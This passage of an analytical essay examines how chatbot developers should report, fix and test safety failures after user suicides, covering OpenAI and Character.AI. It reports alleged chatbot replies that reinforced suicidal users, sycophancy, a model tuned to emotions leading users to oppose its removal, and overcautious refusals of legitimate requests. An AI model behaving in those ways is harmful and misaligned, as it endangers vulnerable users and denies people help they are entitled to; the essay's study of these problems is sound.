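The FDA's 30-day reporting duty already applies to a chatbot developer if its chatbot is a medical device. American law generally treats software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and regulators infer that intention from the product's advertising, instructions and design. Therabot, the chatbot that Heinz and colleagues tested as a treatment for depression and anxiety, would qualify if a company sold it for that purpose. An app that offers general encouragement usually would not qualify.

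European law also defines a medical device by the manufacturer's stated purpose, and the definition includes monitoring and predicting disease. Device makers there must report a death within 10 days under medical-device law that already applies, so the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules does not affect this duty.

ChatGPT's makers present it as a general assistant, so it is probably not a medical device, even though many people discuss depression with it. By November 2025, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. Companies have an awkward incentive to add "this is not medical advice" rather than test a chatbot as a treatment and ask for approval, because the second route brings a duty to report deaths. Adam's Law closes some of this gap for children. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat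 a child's condition, unless it is designed for that and regulated by the FDA.

Developers may also move towards the regulatory boundary unintentionally. Advertising that a classifier can tell which users are about to attempt suicide makes it sound like a diagnostic tool. Companies should get regulatory advice before making such a claim about a safeguard.

### What the public databases record

Since no public authority collects these cases systematically, researchers rely on two public collections. One is the AI Incident Database, where volunteers and editors group published reports about the same event under one entry. Its entry on the Raine case includes OpenAI's statement about the litigation, so readers can compare the company's account with the press coverage. The database contains no internal logs or investigation findings, because the companies haven't published any.

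The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news articles and uses AI to summarise and classify them. Its entry on the November 2025 lawsuits, OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises*, shows how this process can present allegations as fact. The AI-generated explanation acknowledges that the suits only make claims, but it still calls ChatGPT's use "directly linked to multiple suicides" and classifies the event as an AI incident on the grounds that the harms "have occurred". The deaths did occur, but the courts have yet to decide ChatGPT's part in them.

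The entry also combines seven lawsuits, involving four people who died and three who survived, into a single incident. The AI Incident Database has a separate entry for Raine. Totals from the two collections therefore aren't comparable, and a rise in either might reflect more lawsuits, more press interest or a change in how the software groups articles.

Both databases rely on news articles because these articles are public, anyone can check them, and they rarely reveal much that a family has not already disclosed. But a death enters the record only if someone tells a reporter. Sophie Rottenberg's case is known because her mother wrote a newspaper essay. Families without a lawyer, or in countries where suicide carries more stigma, are less likely to appear. The databases are useful for finding cases and comparing published accounts, but not for measuring how often chatbots contribute to deaths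 or determining whether one product is safer than another.

### Confidential and near-miss reporting

A near miss is a failure that could have led to serious harm but didn't, such as a dangerous reply to a user who then phoned a friend. Near misses are far more common than deaths, and a company can learn from them before anyone dies.

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration promises not to use the reports for enforcement, and usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within 10 days. The promise does not cover accidents or crimes. *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (Shrishak, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI.

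Aviation's system of near-miss reporting would need some adjustment for chatbots, because a pilot's near misses are rare and the pilot notices them. OpenAI estimates that about a million ChatGPT users show signs of possible suicidal intent each week. If ChatGPT failed only one in a thousand of them, there would be about a thousand near misses a week, mostly unnoticed and too many to usefully write up one by one. A developer would have to review a random sample of conversations, grade the replies, and report the rate of each kind of failure along with a few anonymised examples. Regulators can't calculate these rates from death reports, which don't show how many such conversations took place.

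AI companies mainly fear lawsuits, so immunity from regulators also wouldn't do much to reassure them. A closer model is an American medical law of 2005, which lets hospitals send their analyses of errors to patient safety organisations. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses or use them in court, but they can still obtain the patient's medical record. An equivalent for chatbots would protect the written analysis a developer prepared for a shared safety body, while leaving the conversations, classifier scores and system logs open to the family's lawyers. Without that limit, a company could hide evidence by labelling its whole investigation a safety report.

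Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommended combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared systems in nine other industries and set out the choices a designer faces, including who reports, how serious an event must be, and whether the reporter stays anonymous. A mandatory report of each suicide where there is reason to suspect a chatbot contributed, with aggregate figures for near misses, would fit Wei and Heim's framework and the numbers above.

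Requiring a report whenever a user died by suicide would be a mistake. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, its American users alone would account for roughly 9,500 reports a year. Regulators would struggle to find the few that described a fault, and the company would have to match its users against death records to file the reports. A threshold of reasonable suspicion, based on the conversation or a credible complaint, would keep the number manageable. But it would also give a careless company a reason not to look for incidents, so the EU code's expectation that companies search for them is worth copying.

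Privacy is a real objection, but a useful report needs little private information. It could give the model version, the user's age group, the length of the conversations, which safeguards activated, the grade of the system's conduct and what the company changed. It should not include the person's name, the transcript or any detail of the method of self-harm or suicide. If a death was widely reported, people might still guess who the user was, so the company should tell the family what it intends to send before sending it.

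Reporting an incident also creates legal risk that is hard to avoid. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI in San Francisco could request a copy of anything the company sends to regulators in Brussels, and the rules that exclude fixes made after an incident from evidence don't usually cover a company's account of what went wrong. Developers may therefore write cautious first reports with little detail. But a family's lawyers can already demand the logs a report would be based on, so staying silent protects a developer less than it might expect.

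Companies may also learn less from sharing incident reports than airlines did, because many airlines fly identical aircraft, whereas each chatbot developer trains its own models. A flaw in one version of GPT-4o may not exist in Gemini. But the weaknesses OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 are probably more general. Any company whose chatbot remembers its users and talks to them for months could have the same problem with long conversations, and could start testing for it as soon as another company reported it.

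## Changing the product after an incident

Reporting an incident does not protect people who are still using the chatbot. Everyone on the same version talks to the same model, so a fault that contributed to one death is probably still present in other people's conversations. The developer's options range from restricting one account within the hour to withdrawing a model that millions of people use. Before making any change, the developer should save a copy of the system, because a hasty fix can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

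### Changes that take hours or days

The narrowest change is to a single account, which can help only if the user survived. The developer can switch off the account's memory, tighten its content limits or have a trained person follow the conversations. OpenAI authorises its reviewers to ban users who plan to harm others. Banning a suicidal user makes much less sense, because that person may lose their only confidant or open a new account where the system has no record of the danger. Restricting one account is enough only if the problem is limited to that account, and the developer can't know that until it has searched other accounts for the same pattern.

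Adjusting a classifier's thresholds affects all users and requires no retraining. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was tuning its thresholds. To limit the harm from false positives, the developer can set more than one threshold. A low score might trigger only a crisis-line message, while a high one blocks the reply or brings in a reviewer. Adjusting thresholds works when the classifier detected the danger but scored it too low. It wouldn't have helped with the image in the Raine record that scored zero, because a threshold low enough to flag that image would flag everything.

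Developers can change system instructions quickly and reverse the changes easily. OpenAI used them overnight to curb the sycophancy of its April 2025 update. They are a reasonable stopgap for the first few days, but chatbots can drift from their instructions, so this fix is probably weakest in the months-long exchanges described in the lawsuits.

The developer can also limit a feature, such as memory, voice, role-play or the length of a session. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes settings that let a parent turn off memory, voice and image generation for a linked account, so OpenAI can evidently turn these features off. Limiting a feature is the right choice when replaying the conversation without it no longer produces the harmful reply. The decision is harder for memory, which can carry a user's hopelessness into every new chat but can also preserve the disclosure that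 makes a later request alarming. Role-play is easier for OpenAI to remove from ChatGPT than it was for Character.AI to give up, because it was most of Character.AI's product.

### Changes that take weeks or months

Routing sends a risky message to a different model from the one the user chose. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route some conversations to its reasoning models, which work through the context before answering. It had found that these models follow safety guidelines more consistently. By 27 September it was testing the system. OpenAI could move this quickly because the safer models already existed.

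Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that routing works message by message and is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. People who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o objected. They had a point about disclosure, because few users would think to ask. Switching models can also change the chatbot's tone just after someone has confided something painful, which they may take as a rebuff. A short visible notice would solve the disclosure problem and might make the change in tone less hurtful. Routing suits a fault specific to one model, provided the classifier can recognize the conversations that need it.

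Developers can also retrain the model itself. Clinicians describe good and bad replies, and engineers turn those judgements into examples and ratings, then train the model on them before a new round of tests. OpenAI deployed a retrained default model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). It had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Retraining is the right remedy when replays produce the fault across many conversations, whatever features are on. It is also the change most likely to have side effects, such as the sycophancy of April 2025, because it alters the model's behaviour on every subject.

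Some failures happen because the signs of risk appeared in an earlier conversation. OpenAI described its remedy in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026). When a user shows signs of serious risk, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note called a safety summary, which ChatGPT can use in later chats if a related concern arises. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time, separately from ordinary memory, and has trained ChatGPT to use them to give safer replies. A question that looks innocent in a new chat may then get a more careful answer because the user talked about dying the week before.

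The drawback is that a private disclosure now carries over into the user's later conversations. OpenAI's reviewers gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A novelist wrongly recorded as suicidal could get guarded answers for weeks without knowing why. The company didn't say in the announcement how long it keeps the summaries or whether users can read and correct them. It should disclose both, although showing a summary to someone in crisis would need care.

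### How quickly the two companies changed their products

For each change, the table shows the time since the death and the lawsuit that brought the company the most attention. These concern Adam Raine for OpenAI and Sewell Setzer for Character.AI. Other incidents may have influenced the later changes.

| Company | Date | Change | Days after the death | Days after the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
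| OpenAI | 4 August 2025 | Break reminders | 115 | 22 before |
| OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default | 118 | 19 before |
| OpenAI | 2 September 2025 | 120-day plan | 144 | 7 |
| OpenAI | By 27 September 2025 | Test of routing | 169 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 29 September 2025 | Parental controls | 171 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 3 October 2025 | Retrained default model | 175 | 38 |
| OpenAI | 20 January 2026 | Age prediction | 284 | 147 |
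| OpenAI | 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | 308 | 171 |
| OpenAI | 14 May 2026 | Safety summaries announced | 398 | 261 |
| OpenAI | 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | 494 | 357 |
| Character.AI | October 2024 | Crisis-line pop-up; limits on sexual chat for minors | About 240 | Same day |
| Character.AI | 12 December 2024 | Separate model for teenagers; parental controls promised | About 290 | About 50 |
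| Character.AI | 25 November 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s | About 640 | About 400 |

Neither company appears to have published when it first learned of the death, so the lawsuit gives only the latest possible date. OpenAI knew about the general problem earlier. On 4 August 2025, it admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that GPT-4o had at times failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It released parental controls 56 days later and age prediction 169 days later. If OpenAI's own systems generated the flags in the Raine record at the time, both delays would instead be counted from December 2024.

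OpenAI and Character.AI both made simple changes within weeks of being sued, but took much longer to make the changes that addressed the central allegation. OpenAI announced its main remedy for risk that builds up over time almost nine months after admitting that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Character.AI responded to Garcia's complaint about her son's relationship with a chatbot by adding pop-ups and filters, but let teenagers continue open-ended chats with characters for another 13 months.

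Announcements also make it seem that a company changed its product more than it did. TechRadar reported that Character.AI listed a pop-up directing users to a suicide-prevention line among its new features in October 2024, and *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024) reports that the company listed it as new again that December. OpenAI's 120-day plan ran to the end of 2025. The company delivered parental controls within the promised month, but one of the plan's four areas of work, a contact whom adults could nominate, was still described as coming "soon" in its February 2026 update. OpenAI had committed to launching as much as possible in 2025, so the delay wasn't strictly a broken promise.

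### Whether the lawsuits drove the changes

Critics say that these companies act when someone sues them, and the timing of the changes fits that claim. Character.AI introduced its first changes on the day Garcia filed her suit, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, and OpenAI published its 120-day plan a week after the Raines filed theirs.

Both companies have replied that the work was already under way. In October 2024, Character.AI said it had invested heavily in safety over the previous six months (Anderson, 2024, *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*). OpenAI said that work on its plan was already under way and that it had begun building features for families earlier in the year. It later promised to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation".

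The reply that these changes were already under way is probably true. New safeguards take time to build, so Character.AI must have had its October changes ready or nearly ready, and OpenAI's break reminders came three weeks before the Raine suit. But a lawsuit can still affect when a company releases something it has been working on for months. The defence also implies, awkwardly for the companies, that they had already recognized the need for these safeguards. A dated internal record of when the team proposed each change, when it was ready and what delayed it would settle most of this argument, but neither company has published one.

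A company can also remove a safeguard that it added voluntarily. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the case for a legal duty of care and argues that voluntary child-safety features "can quietly be walked back". The group notes that Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to the bankrupt Character.AI's technology at $20 million. Character.AI chose to restrict under-18s, and a licensee building a different app might not keep that restriction. Legislators could require such protections whoever runs the service, and a bankruptcy court could make them a condition of a sale.

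### Staying with a user in crisis

The Raines allege that OpenAI should have ended their son's conversations. The company's guidelines at the time were for the chatbot to stay in the conversation, and ending it could convince someone in crisis that talking is useless. But continuing is also dangerous, because months of bad exchanges may already be influencing the model's replies.

A developer can stop the earlier conversation from influencing the model without ending contact with the person. When the risk is high, the system could move the user to a fresh session with a safer model, which would receive a short summary of the danger instead of the full transcript. The new session would drop any fictional character, decline unrelated tasks, and concentrate on keeping the person talking while connecting them with someone who can help. OpenAI's routing and safety summaries could do most of this,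 though the company hasn't described combining them in this way. If the user keeps asking for dangerous information, the model can keep refusing to give it and still respond to everything else they write.

Developers also have to decide how much talk of suicide to allow. A blanket refusal, which OpenAI required in 2022, is easy to write and test and would prevent some terrible replies, but it would also turn away people who want to describe how they feel or who are worried about a friend. Clinicians routinely ask patients about suicide directly, and research has generally not found that asking makes people more suicidal.

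A better rule depends on what the user wants. The model should let people talk about suicidal feelings, and it should ask about their immediate safety and encourage them to contact another person. It should never provide methods, help to conceal a plan or agree that death is the answer. OpenAI's "safe completions" training fits this approach, since it teaches the model to help as far as it safely can instead of refusing outright. Fiction is the hardest case. An adult novelist may have good reason to write about suicide, but someone who disclosed a plan yesterday should not get the same answer to the same request. This is a good argument for letting the model see earlier warnings. OpenAI applies a stricter version of the rule in ChatGPT for Teens, which restricts content about suicide and self-harm, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate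 chatbot* (2026). OpenAI should make sure that restricting this content doesn't stop a frightened 15-year-old from asking for help.

### Protecting minors without identifying every adult

Filters can't remove every risk to young people. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, it cited questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). If the danger lies in months of attachment to a character, the relationship could do damage even when every message is harmless. That is a strong reason to restrict open-ended chat itself. About a tenth of the app's 20 million users stood to lose access to it.

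Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end chatbot access for users under 18. It capped teenagers at two hours a day and lowered the cap until access ended on 25 November. The company planned to check ages with its own tool and an outside service, Persona, and to ask for a facial scan or an identity document if those were inconclusive, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025). Most adults would therefore not have to show identification.

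OpenAI took a similar approach but did not shut minors out. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, when it is used, and the user's stated age. If the model is unsure, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections. An adult misjudged as a minor can send Persona a selfie or, in some countries, an identity document. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says Persona deletes these within seven days and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. The page also lists the general topics a user discusses as a possible signal, so estimating age without an identity check can involve analysing what people talk about.

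OpenAI gave no error rate when it launched the system, but a hypothetical example shows how the errors add up. If a tenth of 100 million users are minors, and the system recognizes 90 per cent of them but mistakes 10 per cent of adults for minors, it would put nine million minors and nine million adults in the teenage version and leave one million minors in the adult version. A more cautious system would identify more of those minors but push more adults towards a face scan. Making the teenage version good enough for misclassified adults to keep using would help.

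The two errors in age estimation also become more serious the more the teen and adult versions differ. NDTV's *OpenAI Brings Age Prediction On ChatGPT To Reduce Exposure To Adult Content* reported that OpenAI introduced age prediction while preparing to allow adult content. The system was therefore partly a condition for loosening the rules for adults. A developer can rely less on age estimates by giving all users the most important protections. Sophie Rottenberg was 29, so no age limit would have changed what ChatGPT said to her. In *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025), Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families, similarly objected that the ban left the features that foster emotional dependency in place for adults.

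OpenAI automatically places anyone who states that they are under 18, or appears to be, in ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version of the chatbot. This version may not suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user. Parents can add controls only if the teenager agrees to link accounts, but OpenAI says it designed the version to be safe without them. Safety without parental controls is the right aim, since Raine's father thought of ChatGPT as a study aid and would have had little reason to set any up. Whether OpenAI has achieved this is disputed. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, which had helped develop the 2025 parental controls, found failures in five areas.

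### Withdrawing a model that people are attached to

Withdrawing a model removes even the faults that nobody has yet been able to describe. It can also be very fast if an earlier version is ready, as one was in April 2025. But people who have confided in a model for months may grieve when it is withdrawn, and some of them are probably the users the developer is most worried about.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Posts that complained most directly of having no choice were more likely to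 frame the protest as a matter of rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners had all chosen to protest in public, so they illustrate attachment to the model but can't establish how common it is.

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. It kept offering the older model for six months, although its own tests had found GPT-5 safer in mental health emergencies. From September, routing provided partial protection. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) describes the company as "vacillating", having restored warmth after complaints about GPT-5 and then been sued over that warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of GPT models, reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, a large protest is poor evidence that a model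 is good for the people protesting, though it is still evidence that they may need help when the model is removed.

The second withdrawal was more orderly, with about two weeks' notice. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had more of the warmth users had missed, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users at the time, so that could have been several hundred thousand people. The company did not mention safety, although GPT-4o was the model at issue in many of the lawsuits. It also let outside developers keep using GPT-4o in their own apps.

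A company that withdraws a model for safety reasons should tell users so, if only because those who move to another app built on the same model would want to know. It should give notice where the danger allows, let people export their conversations, and make human support easy to find in the final weeks. It shouldn't joke about the withdrawal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of 61,846 #Keep4o posts, reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch. Character.AI ended access more considerately by gradually reducing its daily limit, though Jain criticised the company for not addressing the psychological effect on young users who had become dependent. Neither Lai nor Wu measured whether anyone came to harm, so nobody knows how long a good transition should be.

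A developer can also withdraw a model from users without deleting it. Wu found that OpenAI had not released a frozen copy of the later GPT-4o versions used in ChatGPT, and that the newest version available to outside developers dates from November 2024. Independent researchers therefore can't replay many of the disputed conversations, and OpenAI should keep the later versions at least until the lawsuits end.

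### When to suspend a feature before the investigation ends

A full investigation may take months, and waiting for it exposes more people to a suspected fault. Suspending a feature on thin evidence can also harm people like the Replika users who credited the app with stopping their suicidal thoughts.

Certainty that a feature is contributing to deaths is too high a standard for turning it off. If $p$ is the probability that the feature is contributing, $r$ the number of deaths it would then contribute to each month, and $t$ the months left in the investigation, the expected number of deaths from leaving it on is $p \times r \times t$. With a one-in-ten chance of one death a month and six weeks to go, this is about 0.14 deaths. Few people would defend accepting that risk to keep a convenient feature running for six weeks. A developer will rarely know these numbers, but the calculation shows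 why a modest suspicion can be enough to justify turning the feature off.

A workable rule is to suspend the feature immediately when all of the following are true:

- **Severity:** the suspected conduct reinforced a danger, discouraged someone from getting help, or gave harmful assistance. The developer need not have shown that it affected the outcome.
- **Recurrence:** a replay reproduces the conduct, another report resembles it, or engineers cannot rule out a repeat within two days.
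- **Reversibility:** the developer can restore the feature quickly, and losing it for a few weeks is unlikely to hurt the people who use it.

If the conduct is severe and likely to recur but many users depend on the feature, the developer should still act within days, but with a narrower measure. It could route risky conversations elsewhere, restrict access for the most exposed users, or set a daily limit that falls over time. If an engineer can show that severe conduct came from a setting no other account has, fixing that account is enough. If the system missed a warning sign but the chatbot gave no harmful reply, the developer should normally adjust the classifier while the investigation continues.

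The sycophantic update of April 2025 clearly met the rule because it reinforced negative emotions, it reached users generally, and the old version was ready to restore. Character.AI's position was harder. By December 2024 it faced Garcia's suit and a new one in which two Texas families alleged that a chatbot had told a teenager to harm himself. The allegations were unproven, but the company could check them against its records of the conversations. If the records supported them, the rule would have called for a daily limit on teenagers' open-ended chat, lowered over time, starting that winter, about a year before the company introduced one. For OpenAI in August 2025, the rule would have pointed to routing high-risk GPT-4o conversations immediately, using a crude version of the system it was testing a month later.

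The developer should give one named person the authority to suspend a feature at any hour, without first asking the team whose usage figures will fall. That person should record the reason and set a review date, perhaps two weeks away, so that the suspension doesn't become permanent through neglect. The developer should restore the feature only after the repaired version has passed tests that include the conversation in which the original failed.

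## Testing whether the changes work

After changing its product, a developer needs to know whether the change fixed the fault and whether it caused problems elsewhere. It can learn a fair amount within days about how the new version replies, but finding out whether fewer people come to harm requires different data, which no company has published.

### Tests before and after release

Engineers first test the new version by replaying the conversation that went wrong, as they did with the old version when looking for the cause. If the old version replied harmfully in 40 of 100 runs and the new one does so in none, the change works on that conversation. But passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because the team probably used this transcript to design the fix and may have trained the model on it.

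Close variants of the original conversation are a harder test, provided the engineers who built the fix haven't seen them. Testers can change the user's age or language, present the same request as fiction or schoolwork, put fifty messages between a disclosure and a later question, or send an image instead of text. If the new version handles the original but fails on a fifth of the variants, the fix is too narrow. Even a perfect score covers only cases similar to a known failure.

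A replay can't continue past the first changed reply, so developers can test long conversations by having another language model play the user. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a test in which one model receives a profile of a person and talks to the chatbot, and another grades the exchange. Some profiles describe acute suicidal thoughts, and some only hint at them. Others describe people with no current signs of risk, which helps show whether the chatbot overreacts. Simulated users may not write much like real people in distress, and these tests are short compared with the seven months Adam Raine used ChatGPT.

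The developer should write down the grading standard before anyone sees the results. VERA-MH grades replies as best practice, missed opportunity or actively damaging. The middle grade matters because a reply can be kind and harmless without helping the user. Clinicians should grade a sample without knowing which version of the chatbot wrote each reply. An automated grader can grade the rest if it agrees with the clinicians about as often as they agree with each other.

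A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would pass every test for harmful content, so the test set also needs messages that deserve a full answer, such as a nurse's professional question, a request for statistics, or someone saying that they feel hopeless. Graders should also look for replies that withdraw from the conversation without refusing. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd and Vaz, 2025) found that the model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk, contrary to clinical best practice. A high safety score can hide this sort of problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, may get some of its high scores for resisting manipulation because it tends to refuse legitimate requests.

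If the new version passes, the developer can release it to a small random share of users and compare graded samples of conversations from both versions. This is the only test that involves the real product and real people. Its weak point is the choice of conversations to grade. The sample should include some that the classifier didn't flag, because graders who see only flagged conversations will miss the failures that the classifier missed.

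### How many conversations are enough

If the new version's true failure rate were 1 per cent, it would still get through 300 test conversations without a failure about one time in twenty, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. After $n$ independent trials with no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below roughly $3/n$, which is 1 per cent for 300 conversations.

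A 1 per cent failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million such conversations. OpenAI's estimate implies that about a million people a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, so a chatbot with a perfect test record could still fail thousands of people every week. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 test conversations without a failure, and that limit still allows 100 failures per million conversations.

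The rule also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the grader catches every failure. Running one transcript 300 times gives a limit for that transcript only. If the grader misses a fifth of failures, the limit for 300 conversations rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent. Comparing two versions takes more data, because a developer needs about 2,300 graded conversations for each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2 to 1 per cent.

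Companies like to test on difficult cases because failures are common enough there for a few hundred conversations to show a difference.

### OpenAI's October 2025 results

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives several measurements of the default model, which the company had retrained on 3 October. OpenAI reported that substandard responses fell by 65 to 80 per cent across three subjects. For suicide and self-harm, it estimated a 65 per cent fall, which it credited to other new safeguards as well as the model. This estimate comes from real use, so it is more relevant than a laboratory score, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rate.

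For the other tests, OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad answers. Clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide from the retrained model than from GPT-4o, in a sample of 630. An automated grader scored the retrained model as compliant in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, up from 77 per cent for the previous version of GPT-5, which means failures fell by about three-fifths. On a separate set of long, difficult conversations, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable.

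The clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Two clinicians who each approved half the answers at random would agree half the time, so the middle of that range, 74 per cent, is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. That is enough to detect a large improvement, as long as the graders don't know which model they are judging, but not enough to be very confident in a difference of one or two points.

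One of the improvements also disappeared in later scores. In an addendum published the same day, OpenAI reported that acceptable replies had risen from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent on a test of self-harm intent, and from 80.5 to 89.0 per cent on requests for instructions. Weeks later, in the system card for GPT-5.1, it again listed scores for the August and October versions on tests with the same names. The score for instructions still rose, from 85.8 to 94.3 per cent, but both versions now scored 89.3 on intent. OpenAI had warned that its measurements might evolve, and the cases or the grader had presumably changed.

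The 0.15 per cent estimate behind the figure of a million users a week also comes from the October post. The post estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Both numbers depend on the detection system, and OpenAI acknowledged that it tolerates some false positives and that the estimates may change significantly. They are best treated as a rough guide to the size of the group that needs protection. A later rise could reflect better detection, and multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would count many people more than once.

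### Why hard cases don't give the ordinary failure rate

A test set built from known failures has a much higher share of difficult conversations than ordinary use does, so a 9 per cent failure rate on it doesn't mean that 9 per cent of suicidal users get a bad answer. OpenAI says that its error rates don't represent average traffic. The size of an improvement on the test set doesn't carry over to ordinary use either. Suppose 1 per cent of real conversations about suicide resemble the hard cases, and a change cuts failures in those from 23 to 9 per cent but raises failures in all the others from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. The overall failure rate would then rise slightly.

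OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a real example, though it concerns mental health emergencies such as psychosis rather than self-harm. In conversations with simulated users, the share of unacceptable replies fell by 95 per cent, from 18 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 0.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For ordinary conversations, OpenAI forecast that the share would fall by about 40 per cent, from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent.

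OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method behind that forecast. The company takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Graders then count the bad replies. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Among types of disallowed content whose real frequency changed by at least half, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. Tests on difficult prompts predicted it in 7 of 13, about as good as chance. The sample is small and the types covered much more than self-harm, but the result is a serious problem for anyone who treats a better score on difficult prompts as proof of a safer product.

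Replaying traffic can miss rare failures in conversations about self-harm, however. OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thoughts and the chatbot mishandles 1 per cent of those, the failures make up one in 200,000 of all messages, which the test could barely detect. The developer could replay only conversations that a classifier has flagged, but that would leave out the ones the classifier missed.

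The sample also excludes people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Someone who tells a chatbot about a suicide plan has more reason than most users to choose a private setting. The image that scored zero in the Raine record would probably not have been in such a sample.

Evidence from another product also shows a large gap between tests and real use. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reran four published sets of safety tests and then examined 20,000 real conversations with a chatbot built for mental health support. Failures were far more common in the tests than in the real conversations, where the safeguards missed three mentions of self-harm, equivalent to 0.015 per cent of all conversations. That figure includes conversations on every subject, so the failure rate among people who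 mentioned self-harm must have been higher.

### Results since then

In May 2026, OpenAI tested the changes that help ChatGPT connect a request with earlier warning signs. Safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases rose by 50 per cent within long conversations. They rose by 39 per cent on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, in a test that spread the warning signs over several conversations.

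The company again gave no starting rates, but we can calculate their upper limits. Since no score can exceed 100 per cent, a rise of 50 per cent means that at most two-thirds of the earlier responses were safe. By the same reasoning, the earlier system failed at least 28 per cent of the cases spread over several conversations. Seven months before, in October, the company had reported more than 95 per cent reliability in long conversations, which on its own would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved. The two results can both be true because the October test concerned requests for instructions, while the May test used cases where an earlier message changed the meaning of a later one.

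In more than 4,000 evaluations, the safety summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average can hide bad errors. For example, the accuracy average would be about the same if one in six summaries had scored 1 and the rest had scored 5. OpenAI also checked for side effects and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for most people, but the comparison didn't measure what happens to someone whose summary is wrong.

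Newer models have not been consistently safer. The GPT-5.6 card compares how several generations of models respond to self-harm, using simulated users who try to draw out bad replies and a fixed set of difficult cases.

| Model | Acceptable replies, simulated users | Acceptable replies, fixed cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7% | 98.7% |
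| GPT-5.5 | 86.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.6% | 94.5% |

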